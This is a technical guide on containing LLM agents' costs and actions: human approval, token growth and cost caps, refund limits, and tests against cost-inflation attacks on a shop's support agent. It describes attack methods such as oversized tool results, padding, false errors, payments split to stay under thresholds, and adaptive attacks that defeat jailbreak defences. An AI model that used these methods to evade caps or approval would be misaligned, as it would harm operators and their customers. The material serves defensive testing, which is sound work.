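Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took about twice as long and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The combined statement's advantage over the log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They could approve a larger share in practice, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and reviewers may stop expecting them.

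Frequent requests make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 33.6% skimmed requests and 20.6% approved them by default. The researchers also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests. Approving so many requests makes approval a habit, though the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably legitimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had contained too little information.

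Asking users to write rules in advance does not necessarily reduce the burden on them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants set most of their rules to "ask", and that their rules blocked fewer unauthorized actions than either alternative.

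*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a person approves a whole plan instead of each step. If a faulty product entitles forty customers to $12 refunds, the shop's host could show all the refunds in one list with a total of $480. Once a person approves the list, the host would allow only those refunds, each for the listed amount.

The host also has to limit how often an agent can ask for approval. If each unsafe request had a 24% chance of being approved, three independent attempts would give an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that an attacker gets fewer chances if the host allows only one pending request at a time and blocks further requests after denials, but a person may still approve one of the remaining requests by mistake. Approval also cannot replace a limit on the total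 amount paid. In the same tests, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces that needed no approval always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

Reviewers' time is limited too. At 33 seconds per decision, one person would need nearly two hours to handle requests from 200 steered chats, while honest customers waited. The shop can limit requests per customer and give established customers a separate queue. If nobody answers in time, the host should treat the request as refused and tell the customer when staff will look at it.

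## Combining the limits and testing them

No single limit covers every way of running up an agent's costs, so an agent needs several, and someone has to check that they work together. Two research groups have tested combinations of limits against attacks meant to raise these costs.

### Four checks against recorded attacks

Zhang and colleagues combined four checks, which the host applies before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The caps on tool calls are the strict, moderate and relaxed ones given earlier. The table shows the other thresholds.

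| Threshold | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt tokens in a session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth between calls, relative to the first prompt | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

If pₜ is the prompt size at call t, the growth is Δpₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. At the moderate setting, the host stops the run if

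Δpₜ > 10,000, or Δpₜ > 3·p₁ and Δpₜ > 2,000

The minimum of 2,000 tokens prevents an agent with a very short first prompt from triggering the check with an ordinary result.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, comparing each turn's token counts with these thresholds. The checks stopped all 41 at each of the three settings. Without the growth check, four of the six attack types ran until turns 4 to 6 instead of turn 2, and the stealth attack ran until turn 5 instead of turn 3. Spending before the stop rose by a factor of 4.2 to 14.7 for these five types. The cross-tool attack stopped at the same point. Removing any one of the other checks did not affect the five types, because the growth check had already stopped them.

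The recordings therefore hardly tested the other three checks. To test them, the researchers wrote attack sequences that stayed below the 10,000-token growth threshold. One added 9,999 tokens per call, and the prompt-size check stopped it at the third call, after it had cost $0.103. The most expensive sequence made the model write long replies and cost $0.105 before the cost check stopped it.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran 210 legitimate scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model. The moderate growth check wrongly flagged 2 of the 1,050 runs, both of which had very short first prompts. This figure covers only the growth check. No scenario ran for more than eight turns, so the result provides little evidence about long tasks, such as the 60 workflows that every fixed call cap interrupted.

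A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six attack types and raised no false alarms. However, it acted later than the growth check, at turn 4.67 on average rather than 2.33, when the attacks had incurred 26.1% of their recorded cost rather than 5.1%. The researchers had adjusted this version of the growth check after seeing the two false alarms, so its lack of false alarms on those runs is weak evidence that it avoids them.

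### What a replay cannot show

The attacker's text is fixed in a replay, so the test does not show how a real attacker might adapt, for example by returning smaller results in the next session after a run ends at turn 2. It also does not show whether the agent would have recovered after a refusal and answered the user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks tailored to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Those defences try to keep a model from being misled, whereas a cap works even when the model has been. An attacker who adapts to a correctly enforced cap can use the whole allowance but cannot exceed it.

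An attacker who knows the moderate settings can avoid triggering the growth check. Suppose the shop's support agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and each result adds just under 6,000 tokens, which is too few to trigger the check. If this were the only limit, forty model calls would read almost 4.8 million input tokens and cost about $19 without caching. With all four checks, the $0.10 limit would end the run after three calls, at about $0.11 including short replies.

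Besides the 25 live attack sessions described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested the checks on a Mistral model connected to tools through MCP. The host stopped all 10 attack sessions and completed all 20 legitimate tasks. These tests show that the checks can act before the next model call, but the attacks did not adapt to the checks. The legitimate tasks had only four steps, so they stayed below the cap of five consecutive turns. With only 20 such tasks, the true rate of interruption could still be as high as 14%.

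### Budgets for subtasks in live runs

Chen and colleagues tested their framework on τ²-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated user. The 127 test tasks included 39 from retail. The comparison agent had the same subtasks and step limit, but no token budgets, verified milestones or recovery pool. The results therefore show what these controls add to a step limit.

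Without an attack, the controls made little difference to token use or task completion. Agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed the same share of tasks with or without them. In retail, the completion rate with the controls was 5 percentage points lower on Qwen and 7 points higher on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, differences of two or three tasks.

The next table gives Qwen's results at the highest strength of each attack. The comparison agent normally uses 179,400 tokens, and the last column shows how much of the increase above that level the framework avoided.

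| Attack | Tokens without the framework | Tokens with it | Reduction | Share of increase avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| repeated padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
| false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% |

The framework limited token use when results were oversized. As their size rose from 64 to 512 KiB, the protected agent used between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens, while the comparison agent's use more than tripled.

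Under repeated padding, part of the reduction in token use came from abandoned tasks, because agents completed 43% of tasks with the framework and 57% without it. Dividing tokens per task by the completion rate shows that token use per completed task was slightly higher with the framework (about 495,000) than without it (about 482,000).

Four false errors per task are too few to create a long loop, and the run limits were far higher, at 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. Under this attack, Qwen completed slightly more tasks with the framework than without it, but DeepSeek completed fewer. An operator should repeat this test with errors that continue until a limit stops the run.

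Neither research group tested limits on refunds or messages across many sessions. An operator has to test those on the actual system.

### What to measure

Four measures cover both the protection and its cost to legitimate users.

- **Worst-case loss** is the most that the limits allow an attacker to spend or pay out. The operator calculates it from the configuration for one run, one customer and the whole service. Tests can reveal a fault in the calculation or the code, but they cannot prove that the figure is right.
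- **Spending before the stop** is the full cost of an attacked run, including the call that triggered the limit and any calls still in progress. The operator should record it in dollars and count side effects separately. A percentage of the unprotected cost is less useful, because it depends on when the experimenter ended the unprotected run.
- **The false interruption rate** is the number of legitimate runs that a limit stopped, divided by all legitimate runs. If a test of n independent runs has no interruptions, the true rate could still be about 3/n at 95% confidence.
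- **Tasks completed** is the share of tasks whose result the host can confirm in its own records. The operator should measure it with and without the limits, both under attack and in normal use.

A budget test also needs budgets small enough to restrict the agent. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' cost and carbon emissions, varies the budget from a quarter of average use to twice the average. At each level, it records the share of steps allowed, the share of tasks finished and how often an allowed step cost more than the money left. If reservations work correctly, the last figure should be zero.

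### A test procedure

Before running the agent, the operator can search its code for loops without limits, using a tool such as the one by Hou and colleagues. The operator can also use the results to choose test cases. In the project LiteRAG, for example, a planner keeps requesting a plan from the model until the program can parse the reply, and it suppresses the parsing errors. A test that supplies only well-formed replies would not trigger these repeated requests.

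Developers can then test most limits with a scripted model, a small program that returns prepared tool calls in place of a real model, which makes the tests cheap and repeatable. They should also simulate payment and messaging tools. The table lists seven tests for the support agent, using the limits in the configuration below.

| Test | What happens in the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| long legitimate tasks | a real model handles the longest chats from the trial and new difficult ones | the host's records confirm each result |
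| identical calls | every reply requests the same lookup | the shop pays for three lookups |
| varied arguments | each lookup has a new page number or wording | the run stops after 15 lookups |
| calls spread over tools | the agent alternates between lookups and order searches | the run stops after 15 tool calls |
| slow growth | results start small and get longer | no result adds more than 1,000 tokens, and the run costs at most $1.00 |
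| parallel sub-agents | three sub-agents request a call when the budget covers two | at most two calls run |
| many sessions | one customer requests refunds in 200 chats, then 200 customers do so in one chat each | refunds stop at $100 in the first case and at or below $1,000 in the second |

After each attack test, the operator should switch off the first limit that acted and repeat the test. Otherwise, that limit can hide a fault in the next one, as the growth check did in the replays. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data that had two limits working in turn. When the agent repeated a call, its host told it to finish with a summary. This ended 12 of 14 loops, and the call cap ended the other two. The scripted tests included a model that stopped when told to and one that never did, and the support agent needs both kinds of test.

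To test parallel calls, the operator can reuse Khan's test with three sub-agents and add failures, such as a lost reply, a duplicate message or a crash between reservation and settlement. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes a case in which two workers are allowed one payment each. The first worker's payment request times out, and the system returns that worker's allowance to the shared budget. The second worker makes its own payment and then another with the returned allowance. The delayed first payment then goes through, so three payments are made from a budget meant for two.

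The same paper adds this refund-after-timeout fault to its system to check that the tests detect it. An operator can do the same by removing a lock or resetting a counter. If the tests still pass, they do not cover that protection.

Tests that span sessions should use a simulated clock, so that 30 days pass in minutes. They should include actions just before and after midnight and a restart of the host during an attack. Finally, a tester who knows every threshold should try to cause the largest possible loss over several rounds, using simulated payments and a real model. The operator should repeat the whole procedure after changing the model, the tools or the framework.

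### A complete configuration for the support agent

The values below assume 1,000 chats a day. The parcel question costs about $0.13 in model and tool charges without caching. The values are examples, and a real shop would replace them with figures from its own trial. All limits include retries and sub-agents, and the host reserves the highest possible cost before each paid call. These limits apply to one run:

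| Limit | Value | Reason | What gets past it | What catches that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size of a tool result | 1,000 tokens | later calls pay for the result again | many results of ordinary size | cap on model calls |
| length of a reply | 1,000 tokens | keeps reservations small | many long replies | run budget |
| model calls | 30 | ends any loop | several tool calls in one reply | tool quotas |
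| order searches | 20 | legitimate chats rarely need more than 12 | searches from many chats at once | shop-wide search rate |
| paid lookups | 20 | legitimate chats rarely need more than 14 | useless lookups below the quota | progress check |
| identical lookups, after normalising | 3 | stops a stuck agent early | reworded searches | progress check |
| tool calls without a new milestone | 15 | stops varied but useless calls | more useless calls after each milestone | cap on model calls |
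| texts | 3 | nobody can unsend a text | texts to the same phone from another chat | limit per phone |
| refunds | $50 | the loss the shop accepts from one chat | refunds in another chat | limit per customer |
| model and tool charges | $1.00, including $0.10 for recovery | limits the bill for any mix of calls | charges in another chat | customer budget |

The remaining limits apply across runs, so the host keeps their counts in shared storage.

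| Limit | Value | Reason | What gets past it | What catches that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| texts to one phone | 4 in any 24 hours | protects the recipient | texts to many phones | text quota per run and shop budget |
| refunds to one customer | $100 in any 30 days | new chats do not renew it | several accounts, or steered chats of honest customers | shop-wide refund limit |
| all refunds | $1,000 in any 24 hours, with $700 reserved for accounts over 30 days old | the largest daily loss the shop accepts | theft just below the limit every day | daily review by staff |
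| charges for one customer | $2.00 in any 24 hours | enough for about 15 ordinary chats | many accounts | shop budget |
| all model and tool charges | $300 in any 24 hours | just over twice an ordinary day | a leaked key used outside the host | provider's cap |
| all order searches | 5 a second | protects the database | a slow, steady load | customer and shop budgets |
| model provider's cap | $5,000 a month | covers every program on the account | refunds, texts and spending during metering delays | refund and text limits, and the shop budget for calls through the host |

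If caching works, the budget can cover a run that reaches the step cap. A run with 30 model calls, 20 paid lookups, 3 texts and replies of 200 tokens needs about $0.88, including the last reservation, and $0.90 is available for ordinary work. Without caching, the host would refuse the 19th model call even with no tool charges. The shop should test long chats with an empty cache and raise the budget if it interrupts too many of them.

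The host refuses any lookup that exceeds a limit and ends the run after three refusals. It sends refund requests above $50 to a person, who can approve them only within the customer and shop limits. If the run reaches its budget or step cap, the customer receives a fixed message with a link to staff.

With these values, one run can cost the shop at most $51. One customer can cost it up to $160 in 30 days ($100 in refunds and $60 in charges), and the whole service can lose up to $1,300 in any 24 hours through the host. An attacker with 150 accounts could still use up the $300 daily allowance for charges and leave other customers without the agent. If this happened every day, the provider's monthly cap could take the agent offline after about 17 days. The shop should alert staff well before either limit is reached, for example when charges reach $200 in a day, and keep a way for customers to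 get help without the agent.
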